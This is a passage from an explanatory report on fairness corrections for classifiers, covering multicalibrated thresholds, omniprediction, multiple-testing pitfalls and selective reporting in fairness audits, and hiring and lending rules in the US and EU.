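Hu and colleagues' method requires each person to belong to exactly one group, so an organisation that cares about both sex and age would have to treat every combination of the two as a separate group. With $k$ overlapping groups, there can be $2^k$ combinations. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, showed that the best correction for these overlapping groups needs only $k$ numbers, one multiplier $\lambda_g$ for each group $g$.

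Take equal false positive rates as the criterion. Let $g(x)$ now be 1 if the person belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\beta_g$ be the group's share of all the people with negative outcomes. A person's multipliers combine into

$$s(x)=\sum_g\lambda_g\,\big(g(x)-\beta_g\big).$$

Rejecting somebody with score $R$ costs $R$ expected errors. Accepting them costs $1-R$, which the constraints change to $(1-R)(1+s)$. Accepting is therefore better when

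$$R(x)>\frac{1+s(x)}{2+s(x)} .$$

If $s$ is zero, the threshold is 0.5, and if $s$ is below −1, the classifier accepts the person whatever their score.

For example, suppose half of the people who would default are women and a fifth are over 60. The calculation gives a multiplier of 0.4 for women, whose false positive rate would otherwise be too high, and −0.5 for people over 60, whose rate would be too low. These two numbers determine four thresholds:

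| | $s$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Woman over 60 | −0.2 | 0.44 |
| Younger woman | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Man over 60 | −0.6 | 0.29 |
| Younger man | −0.1 | 0.47 |

The correction equalises rates only for the groups on the list, so protecting women over 60 in particular would take a third multiplier.

The accuracy guarantee again depends on how the organisation trained the score. It must be multicalibrated for the groups, for the benchmark rules, and for every combination of a group and a benchmark rule. When groups overlap, it must also be calibrated among the people whom each possible later correction would accept, since otherwise the organisation could not trust its own estimate of a correction's errors. All of these requirements involve the groups, so the list has to exist before training. If the score meets them up to an error of $\alpha$, the corrected classifier makes at most

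$$5\alpha+4\sqrt\alpha$$

more errors, as a share of the population, than the best benchmark rule that satisfies the constraints. The square root makes this expensive. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows up to 45 percentage points of extra error, and getting down to 5 points takes an $\alpha$ of about 0.00015.

At that precision and with ten groups, the algorithm would in theory adjust the multipliers for about 70 billion rounds. In practice, Globus-Harris and colleagues used 2,000 rounds. They predicted outcomes in Pennsylvania census records, with overlapping groups defined by sex and race. At a tolerance of 0.01, the largest violation was 0.0098 and the error rate was 19.9%. Tightening the tolerance to 0.003 increased the error only modestly.

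This is good evidence that the algorithm meets its constraints quickly. It does not test the accuracy guarantee, because the score came from an ordinary gradient-boosting package without any step to make it multicalibrated. The tolerance also applies to gaps weighted by group size, so a racial group that makes up less than 1% of the population could not have violated it.

Each round takes little computation because it only moves thresholds. Globus-Harris and colleagues compare this with a well-known method of constrained training that needs roughly $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ training runs for a single set of constraints, where $k$ is the number of groups and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. For ten groups and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 23,000 runs, and changing the tolerance means starting again. They conclude that even an organisation that eventually wants equal error rates should train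 a score that is accurate for every group and impose equality afterwards, so that it can later relax, tighten or replace the constraint.

Hu and colleagues allow a wider range of goals and constraints than Globus-Harris and colleagues, who cover only the error rate and common fairness criteria. However, the computing and data needed for Globus-Harris and colleagues' method grow only polynomially with the number of overlapping groups, and the score does not have to become more precise as the list gets longer.

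### Guarantees about losses are not guarantees of fairness

Much of the later research lets people choose a loss after training but says nothing about equality between groups. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, imagine a hospital where a doctor in intensive care, a discharge planner and an actuary all use the same predictions. Each has a different loss and cares about different, possibly overlapping, groups of patients. A panpredictor is a score that serves all of them. For every loss and every group $g$ on lists drawn up beforehand, acting on the score costs members of the group at most

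$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{P(g)}}$$

more on average than the best benchmark rule for that loss and group. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the allowance is 0.02 for a quarter of the population and 0.1 for a group of 1%, so small groups get more protection than they do under a tolerance weighted by size.

Like a bias bounty, this guarantee limits the avoidable loss in each group, not the difference between groups. The lender's original shared threshold would therefore satisfy the guarantee for the error rate.

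*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) proved that a score can be an omnipredictor without being calibrated, or even correct on average. In its example, people have several yes/no features, all combinations are equally common, and the outcome is positive if the number of yeses is odd. Each benchmark rule looks at only one feature, which on its own gives no information about the outcome, so a score of 0.5 for everyone is an omnipredictor. Moving a score towards the truth never makes the decisions based on it worse, whatever the loss, so the score is still an omnipredictor if it is raised to 1 for everyone whose outcome is positive. The average score is then 0.75, although only half of the people have positive outcomes.

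A fairness correction that uses such a score could leave a large gap between groups. Suppose 100 members of one group have these scores and the classifier accepts the 50 who score 1. The simulated population contains 75 people with positive outcomes, so the true positive rate appears to be 67% when it is actually 100%. If another group has accurate scores and a true positive rate of 67%, the organisation would conclude that it had achieved equal opportunity despite a gap of 33 percentage points.

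Casacuberta and colleagues also studied a stronger property, loss outcome indistinguishability. It requires that the difference in loss between acting on the score and following any benchmark rule be about the same in the simulated population as in the real one. They proved that, under mild conditions on the losses, this property is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Their theorem covers losses rather than constraints, but Theorem 4.4 also relies on calibration and multiaccuracy, within each group.

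Other work studies constraints that don't compare groups. In *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025) consider a forecaster who publishes a daily prediction, for example of electricity prices. Households, factories and other users base decisions on it, and each has a limit to respect over time, such as a budget or a minimum output. In the simplest version, a user permanently drops any action that would have broken a limit on some past day and takes the best remaining action according to the forecast. A user with five actions can exceed a limit by at most five units in total, however long the process lasts. Over $T$ days, the user's total shortfall compared with the best action that always respects the limits grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

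Statistical parity does not suit this method. Accepting a woman raises the women's acceptance rate, and accepting a man raises the men's, so each acceptance on its own appears to move away from parity. The simplest version of the method would soon stop accepting anyone. The constraints are not really chosen later either, because the forecaster's algorithm takes every user's goal and limits as input. Bechavod and colleagues cite the two 2022 papers, by Hu and colleagues and by Globus-Harris and colleagues, as the work on group fairness constraints.

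### How much data the guarantees need

Guarantees for losses also need fewer records than those that support fairness constraints. Balakrishnan and colleagues showed that a panpredictor needs a number of records proportional to about $\log(\text{number of groups})/\varepsilon^2$ if its scores may be random, and $\log(\text{number of groups})/\varepsilon^3$ if they must be deterministic. Both figures also depend logarithmically on the number of benchmark rules. In June 2026, Noarov and Roth showed in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate is enough for deterministic scores too.

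Random scores are awkward in practice because identical people can receive different scores and an auditor cannot reproduce them. But drawing each person's score once and keeping it can break calibration. In Noarov and Roth's example, one type of person never has a positive outcome and another, equally common type always does. The model gives people of the first type a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second type. This is calibrated, since a third of the people who score 1/3 have positive outcomes. If the model instead draws one score for each whole type, its average calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth avoid this by estimating a range for the true probability of each type that appears often in the data, and restricting its scores to values near that range. The more often a type appears, the narrower its range and the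 less error fixing its score can add.

*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) works out the resources needed to achieve calibrated multiaccuracy, which Theorem 4.4 requires when there is only one group. The next table compares the guarantees for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a list of 1,000 groups or benchmark rules. The figures ignore constants and some logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparing the guarantees with one another.

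| Guarantee | Kind of score | Records | Supports fairness constraints named later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panprediction | Random or fixed | 70,000 | No, only losses in each group |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Random | 170,000 | Yes, if it holds inside each group |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Fixed | 480,000 | Yes, if it holds inside each group |
| Multicalibration | Random or fixed | 1,100,000 | Yes, for more kinds of goal, if it holds inside each group |

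An organisation whose groups do not overlap can meet the condition in the last column by learning a separate score for each group and combining them, but it needs enough records from every group. Going from 1,000 to a million groups or rules adds only about 70,000 to the number of records needed for multicalibration, while halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies that number by nearly eight. For fixed scores with calibrated multiaccuracy, Lu and colleagues prove that the smaller number of records is enough, but running their method directly could take exponential time.

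## What goes wrong when groups or criteria are picked after seeing the results?

Even with a score that supports constraints chosen later, an organisation has to check its decisions on a limited number of records. If it picks groups or criteria after looking at those records, it can mistake chance differences for discrimination, or tune a correction that looks fair only on the records it used. The organisation and its critics can also report only the results they like. More data reduces false alarms and overfitting but doesn't prevent selective reporting.

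### Chance differences between groups

Suppose a classifier treats 20 groups identically, and an auditor tests each group for a disparity at the 5% level, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Auditors reach this number of tests quickly if they compare groups in pairs, since seven groups form 21 pairs. (Tests on pairs are not independent, so 64% is then only a rough guide.)

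Small groups make the problem worse because their measured rates vary more. Suppose the classifier accepts 30% of people in every group. In a sample of 50 people from one group, the measured acceptance rate is off by 10 percentage points or more about one time in six. With 20 such samples, the chance that at least one is off by that much is 97%. In samples of 500 people, an error of that size almost never happens.

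In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes/no attributes and an unbiased classifier that classified 75% of them correctly. In a sample like this, a gap of about 17 percentage points in error rates is statistically significant at the 5% level, uncorrected for multiple testing, and about 50 of the 1,000 attributes should reach that level by chance. Two people who share none of these attributes could each find one on which the classifier seems biased against them.

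The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Meding and Hagendorff applied it to a model that predicts how much health care Americans use, with 134 yes/no attributes in the data. The table shows the gaps by race, in percentage points, with confidence intervals.

| Criterion | Gap | Interval if race is the only attribute | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
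|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Equal error rates | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Statistical parity | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

All three gaps are statistically significant without the correction, but only the gap in acceptance rates is significant with it. Any auditor would test race, and with a list of ten attributes the gap in error rates would still have been significant. But a developer can abuse the correction by adding 124 irrelevant attributes to the list, so that the gap in error rates is no longer significant. The auditor should therefore settle the list before seeing the results, because the correction is only as trustworthy as the list.

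Reporting only the largest gap has the same problem as testing many groups, because the auditor picked it for being extreme. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of software that moderates online content, therefore tests every pair of groups and applies a slightly less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. It also counts only the relevant items in each test, so a group's sample size for false positive rates is its number of harmless items, which can be much smaller than its total.

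Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it is likely to miss real disparities. An auditor can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the measured one if there is no real difference. Suppose tests on ten groups give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.03, and five values above 0.2. At a level of 10%, Bonferroni flags the two groups with p-values below 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on, and flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Here it flags five groups. On average, at most a tenth of the procedure's flags are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) aims for the same kind of guarantee.

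### Corrections that work only on the audit data

These methods assume that the auditor chose the tests without looking at the data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied what happens when each choice depends on earlier results.

Suppose a lender's audit data includes 500 women and 500 men with the same score, and the lender can accept half of them. It wants to favour women here to make up for a gap elsewhere, but it won't know the sex of future applicants. So it looks at 100 other yes/no details, such as whether the application number is even. Each is unrelated to sex, and both answers are equally common. For each detail, the lender checks which answer is more common among the women in the audit data and gives a point to every applicant with that answer. It then accepts the applicants with the most points.

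In the audit data, about 60% of the women and 40% of the men get loans, but among new applicants the rates are equal. Each detail differs between women and men by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, by chance, but the points system adds up 100 of these differences.

A Bonferroni correction for 100 tests would not catch the mistake. It treats gaps of up to 11 points as possible chance results. That would be enough if the lender had tried the 100 details separately and kept the best one, which would have a gap of about 9 points. But the lender combined the details into a points system and could have scored each one either way, so it was in effect choosing among $2^{100}$ systems.

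Testing the points system on fresh records would expose it. The trouble starts when the lender sees the result, changes the system and tests it on the same records again. Dwork and colleagues propose a "reusable holdout" for this situation. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The lender puts some records in a training set, which it can use freely, and the rest in a holdout set, which only the algorithm can see.
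2. The lender asks for an average, such as the share of applicants who are women and get loans.
3. The algorithm calculates the average on both sets. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average.
4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

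In the example, the training average would be 30% and the holdout average about 25%, so the lender would get an answer near 25%. The lender learns only that a result holds up or, if it doesn't, an approximate figure. That is too little information to fit a new system to chance patterns in the holdout set.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of overfitted results grows more slowly than the square of that size. But for 100 questions, at most ten overfitted results, and answers within 5 percentage points with 95% probability, the paper's formula requires about 55 million holdout records. Using a fresh batch for every question would require only about 166,000 records in total. By these formulas, the reusable holdout needs fewer records only if the lender asks more than about 30,000 questions.

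Simple corrections are less vulnerable. Dwork and colleagues note that choosing adaptively within a class of limited complexity does no harm if the sample is large enough for the whole class. The possible thresholds for a single group form such a class. In a group of 1,000 people, there is a 95% probability that the measured acceptance rates at all possible thresholds are within about 4 percentage points of the true rates. A lender can therefore adjust the threshold for a group of that size as often as it likes without much risk. With 50 people, the margin is 19 points. This fits Narla's finding that threshold corrections failed less often when groups had to meet a minimum size.

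### Picking a favourable split

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, showed how much a fairness result can depend on which records happen to be in the test set. Using 2,754 mortgage records from Boston, they trained four types of model to give women and men equal acceptance rates. They repeated this for ten random splits, each with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table shows the gap in acceptance rates, in percentage points, on average and on the split where logistic regression did best.

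| Model | Average of ten splits | Chosen split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average, but a developer who reported only one chosen split could present it as the fairest. Similarly, the neural network with the largest average gap, 10.8 points, had a gap of only 0.7 points on one split.

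Black and colleagues also tested Kearns and colleagues' method for protecting many subgroups on a German credit dataset with 1,000 records. Logistic regression again had the largest average gap, 9.9 points, but on the first of five splits it had the smallest, 0.9 points. This result is weaker evidence because much of the variation could be noise. If the test sets again contained 200 people and about 70% of each sex were accepted, the measured gap would have a standard error of more than 6 points. Each new split changes both the training and the test data, so these experiments cannot separate the effects of unstable models from those of imprecise measurements. Either problem is still a good reason not to choose a model based on a single split.

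The choice of place also affects the gap. Black and colleagues trained a logistic regression on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston. The gap was 8.7 points there and 30.6 points in a more rural area nearby. Averaging over random splits of the Suffolk records would not have revealed this difference.

### Picking a favourable criterion or evaluation

A lender can also choose among results that are all accurate. Meding and Hagendorff calculated 12 fairness measures by race for the health care model. Four pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against black people. For widowed people, two pointed one way and ten the other. Someone who wanted to accuse or defend the model could therefore find a measure to cite. The majority doesn't settle which way the model is biased, because several of the measures overlap and some of the differences may be due to chance.

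Meding and Hagendorff also simulated a classifier whose accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups. Several measures showed a significant bias, even after a Bonferroni correction, but statistical parity and two others did not. A larger sample would not settle the disagreement, because the measures assess different things. Meding and Hagendorff cite the dispute over COMPAS as an example of how this can happen, but do not accuse ProPublica or Northpointe of manipulation.

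Choosing among analyses after seeing the results can mislead even when the fairness criterion stays fixed. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) used a single measure, the equalized odds difference, for models that predicted which low-income Americans have public health insurance. This measure is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, from 0 (equal) to 1. The study used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats an analysis for every combination of reasonable choices.

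They first combined nine design choices, such as the type of model, whether to include race, and the decision threshold, to produce 61,440 models. Then they evaluated each model in 28 ways, by varying three choices:

- whether to compare every racial group or only white people with everybody else
- whether to leave some racial groups out of the evaluation
- which of seven populations to use, such as everyone, citizens only or people in Los Angeles

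For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest results differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation had a difference of 0.64 when Simson and colleagues compared all racial groups in the full test data, but zero under another evaluation, although the model and its predictions had not changed.

The 94.5% figure probably exaggerates how easily a developer can hide a real disparity. When the evaluation compares every racial group, it uses the largest gap between any two, and the smallest group makes up only 0.01% of the data, or ten people in 100,000. If two of those ten have positive outcomes, the group's true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a gap close to 100 percentage points may be due to chance. Merging all the smaller groups removes this noise, but it can also hide a real disparity that affects, say, black people. The study therefore doesn't separate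 false alarms from selective reporting.

The same problem may affect the results about model design. The most influential choice was whether and how to balance the random split between training and test data, which accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the fairness measure. This choice can affect which members of very small groups end up in the test data. The analysis gave similar results with five different random seeds, so the pattern is not due to one particular split, but it may not hold for data without such small groups.

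### Bounds that hold for every group on the list

An auditor who states a collection of groups in advance can look at all the results and then safely pick any group from it. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, provide confidence bounds for this purpose. Their method, a bootstrap, redraws the audit records at random many times, with replacement. For each redraw, it calculates how far every group's disparity has moved from its original value, scales this by the group's size, and keeps the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements, $t^*$, gives the lower bound for every group $G$:

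$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{lb}}(G)=\hat\epsilon(G)-t^*\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{P_n(G)^2}.$$

Here $\hat\epsilon(G)$ is the measured disparity, $P_n(G)$ is the group's share of the audit records, and $\hat s(G)$ is the scaling factor. In large samples, all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability. The collection of groups can be infinite but must have a finite VC dimension. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, the method accounts for overlap between groups, so the bounds can be tighter.

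Cherian and Candès applied their methods to 6,781 COMPAS records and dozens of groups defined by race, sex and age. Controlling the false discovery rate at 10%, they flagged groups whose false positive rates were more than 5 percentage points above average. These included nearly every group of people under 25, so the disparity was not only about race. They then tested predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS. Among people labelled high-risk, black defendants were at least 1.9 points more likely to reoffend than white defendants, with 90% confidence. But a comparison by race alone would not have shown that women, women under 25 and white women under 25 were all more than 5 points less likely to reoffend than the average person with that label.

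The bounds are weak for small groups. Above a size that the auditor sets, such as 1% of the records, a group one tenth as large as another has a margin about three times as wide. Below that size, its margin is 100 times as wide. Small samples can also break the guarantee, as in one simulation with 400 records, where the method gave at least one false certificate 17% of the time although the limit was 10%. In another simulation, with 100 records, it certified only 4% of the groups that deserved a certificate. With 1,600 records, it certified 57%.

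For this reason, failing to find a disparity is not evidence of fairness. A developer could exploit this by testing on as few people as possible. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical models, marks groups below a minimum size as too small to test and calculates how large a disparity each test could detect. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) measures both missed violations and false flags in simulated audits of 1,000 people in 26 groups, or about 38 per group.

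Cherian and Candès argue that a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, so they apply the stricter standard to certificates. A developer who claims that a classifier is fair should have to show that the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, and a critic who claims that it is unfair should have to show that the whole interval lies outside it.

### Committing in advance or reporting everything

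Simultaneous bounds do not protect against tuning the classifier on the audit data. The safest remedy is fresh data for each round of changes, but an organisation that divides its records among ten rounds gets margins of error in each round about three times as wide as it would with all the records. Black and colleagues suggest hidden test sets for some uses, but note that developers can overfit even to a hidden set if they can test on it repeatedly, so somebody has to replace it regularly.

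Preregistration addresses the choice of criterion by having the organisation record the groups, the criterion, the tolerance and the method of evaluation before it sees any results. Black and colleagues also want developers to record every analysis they run. But an organisation that already has the data can look at it first and register afterwards. Preregistration also does not justify the criterion itself. A lender that commits to equal acceptance rates in advance still has to explain why it does not compare repayment rates.

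Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the results of every evaluation, so that readers can see whether a favourable figure is typical. This takes little computation when the model is fixed, since their 28 evaluations needed no retraining. But the share of evaluations a model passes means little, because it depends on which evaluations are chosen. A developer could add many lenient ones, and a critic could add many that compare tiny groups. Simson and colleagues included some practices they strongly discourage, such as leaving out minorities, to show what effects those practices have.

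Meding and Hagendorff are more doubtful about reporting every criterion, because the criteria can contradict each other. They recommend that the organisation report the criteria it can justify and, if it shows any others, explain why it dismissed them. The two recommendations are compatible if the organisation names one main criterion in advance and publishes the rest as background. *KAISEN* does this: it bases its formal test on equalized odds and reports calibration only as a description.

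Published results also need enough detail for readers to interpret them. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that an audit should disclose when some people's race or sex is unknown. If members of one group are more likely to withhold this information, its members who are included in the comparison may not represent that group.

### Finding harms that nobody listed

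A list of groups fixed in advance can miss the people who are harmed. An organisation that lists only sex and race might never notice that its classifier rejects nearly all self-employed women under 30. If the organisation may not check groups outside the list, a rule meant to prevent manipulation would protect the classifier from criticism.

To avoid choosing and testing groups on the same data, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the audit records in two. The auditor can search the first half in any way, for example with a decision tree that finds groups with unusual error rates, and then test a short list of these groups on the second half. Because the search did not use the second half, the list is fixed in advance for that half, even though the auditor wrote it after seeing results from the first.

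Suppose an auditor splits 10,000 records in half, searches the first half, and finds 200 self-employed women under 30 whose acceptance rate is 15 points below the average of 30%. If the second half contains another 200 such women, the margin of error there is about 6 points. A chance difference will usually shrink to less than that, while a real gap of 15 points will almost certainly show up again. Without the split, the margin for all 400 would have been 4.5 points, but it would not have been valid, because the auditor picked the group for its gap.

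The auditor can safely use the second half of the data only once, unless they limit what each test reveals. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a way to confirm findings that gives only yes or no answers. People outside the organisation can also do the exploring, for example through bias bounties.

Fresh data can show that a disparity is real, but it can't show whether the disparity matters. The split of accepted women and rejected men, which makes any useful classifier look unfair, would pass every confirmation test, so somebody still has to decide which groups count. If the organisation then corrects its classifier for a confirmed group, it needs another set of records to check the correction, because it has already used both halves of the original data.

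## How do regulators and organisations handle the limits?

Most organisations start their list of groups from discrimination law, which names characteristics such as sex and race. Some regulators also specify a fairness measure and a tolerance. The organisation decides the rest, often based on the data it already holds.

### Who fixes the list?

The table compares three sets of rules that apply to classifiers used in hiring. The European rules also cover many other uses.

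| | Groups | Measure | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Each sex, and each racial or ethnic group above about 2% of the workforce | Hiring rate divided by the highest group's rate | 0.8, as a rule of thumb |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (enforced since 2023) | Each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two | The same ratio, or a similar one for scores | None |
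| EU AI Act (2024) | Those that EU discrimination law protects | None | None |

The American guidelines contain the "four-fifths rule", a form of statistical parity that allows one group's selection rate to be as low as four-fifths of another's. An employer that hires 50% of the men who apply stays within the rule by hiring at least 40% of the women, and one that hires 5% of the men by hiring at least 4% of the women. An employer that falls short can still defend its test or interview by showing that it is related to the job.

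The rule does not cover loans, but the lender in the first section can illustrate how it would affect errors. That lender accepts 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, a ratio of 0.43. The way to reach 0.8 with the fewest expected errors is to accept 62.5% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, which raises expected errors from 56 to 61.5. Exact parity would raise them to 64.

Official questions and answers on the guidelines, published in 1979, require employers to compare men with women and racial groups with one another. They do not require comparisons between subgroups such as black women and white men, on the ground that a procedure without adverse impact by sex or race is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. That assumption can fail, a problem known as fairness gerrymandering. If equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women apply, and an employer hires 30% of the black men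 and white women but 10% of the others, the ratio of hiring rates is 1 between the sexes and 1 between the races, but 0.33 between black women and either black men or white women.

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to have a bias audit before they screen people with AI, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* mentions. Every year, an independent auditor calculates impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and the employer publishes a summary. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

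The law sets no maximum gap, so the employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The EU AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. Developers must choose how to measure bias themselves. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses, to December 2027 at the latest.

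European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, so a developer may lack the labels it needs to test for discrimination. The Act therefore allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deleting it protects privacy but makes it harder to change the fairness criterion later.

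### The American retreat from disparate impact

The four-fifths rule is part of American disparate-impact law. Under that law, an employer can be liable for a practice that is neutral on its face but excludes more of one group than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which instructed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as they could.

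Many US agencies have since moved away from disparate-impact liability. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and push companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Department of Labor removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money, from 2 July 2026.

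In the largest change, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded on 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* explains that, under the office's reading, an employer would only have to show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. A challenger would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and produces a smaller disparity.

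The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind them. In July 2026 it projected a final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the rescission to the White House for review.

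In July the EEOC (2026) proposed dropping the annual reports in which large employers state the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category. The commissioners voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December, NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reported. These reports cover existing staff, so they could not have been used to calculate a classifier's acceptance rates. A separate proposal in the commission's plans matters more for corrections because it would end employers' duty to keep records that let them analyse their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

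Title VII still contains disparate-impact liability, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, according to National Law Review. American employers therefore face much the same legal risk from a disparity, but with less official guidance on how to measure or justify it. They have more freedom to choose which groups to compare and how large a disparity to tolerate, and so more opportunity to report selectively. The same article advises employers to keep analysing their workforce data under attorney–client privilege, which is legally sensible but keeps the results from people who could check them.

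Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argues that the right legal test for an automated screen is whether it measures what the job requires. Her argument doesn't depend on any particular ratio. A disparity is only the reason to apply the test, and an employer whose classifier passes can keep using it.

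### Why an American lender cannot simply set two thresholds

The standard post-hoc correction gives each group its own threshold. American lenders cannot use this correction for race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics, and, with narrow exceptions, its implementing regulation bars lenders from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit decision. Whatever its reasons, a lender has considered race if it accepts a black applicant with a score of 0.4 and rejects a white applicant with the same score.

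Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The lender in the first section shows how much this can matter. Suppose it may use only the score, and gives applicants who score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 the chances $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of a loan. Equal acceptance rates then require

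$$50a+20b+20c+10d \;=\; 10a+20b+20c+50d,$$

so $a=d$. The lender has to treat its best and its worst applicants alike. It makes at least 92 expected errors, compared with 64 under separate thresholds.

A lender with more information about its applicants could do better by relying on features that differ between the groups, but choosing features for that reason comes close to using race itself. The same objection applies to methods that replace a person's race with an estimate of it, such as Xian and Zhao's, because the threshold would still depend on the estimate.

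Lenders can use group labels for testing. A common approach is to train many models that never receive race as an input, measure the gap in acceptance rates for each, and pick one that has a smaller gap and is nearly as accurate. Lawyers call this a search for a less discriminatory alternative. Testing is harder outside mortgage lending, where the rules generally stop lenders from asking about race, so lenders have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

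American law also treats changes made before a test is taken differently from changes made afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing that white candidates had done much better than black ones. Under the ruling, an employer may do this only with strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, but it may consider racial fairness while designing a test. A correction computed on old records and applied to future applicants seems closer to designing a test than to discarding results, but it would still break the rule against separate cutoffs.

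Other countries are less strict. McConvey and colleagues note that human rights frameworks in Canada permit the use of demographic data to promote equity.

### What the software asks for

Fairlearn, an open-source package that began at Microsoft, includes ThresholdOptimizer, which computes separate thresholds for each group. The user chooses a fairness criterion when setting it up. Fitting the thresholds requires each person's features, true outcome and group. If the user supplies two attributes, such as sex and race, the tool treats every combination as a group. It also requires the group label for every new decision, so an American lender could not use it to correct for race.

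If a user names no criterion, the default is statistical parity. The constraint is still set before the calculation starts, but perhaps nobody in the organisation chose it.

The main post-hoc tools in IBM's AI Fairness 360 require the user to say which groups are "privileged" and which are "unprivileged". One of them, reject option classification, changes only the decisions where the model's prediction is least certain. It accepts borderline people from the unprivileged group and rejects borderline people from the privileged one. Its default criterion is statistical parity, with a tolerance of five percentage points in either direction. If the user swaps the labels, the tool can favour the wrong people, and it cannot check the labels against who is disadvantaged outside the data.

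### How teams choose groups and measures

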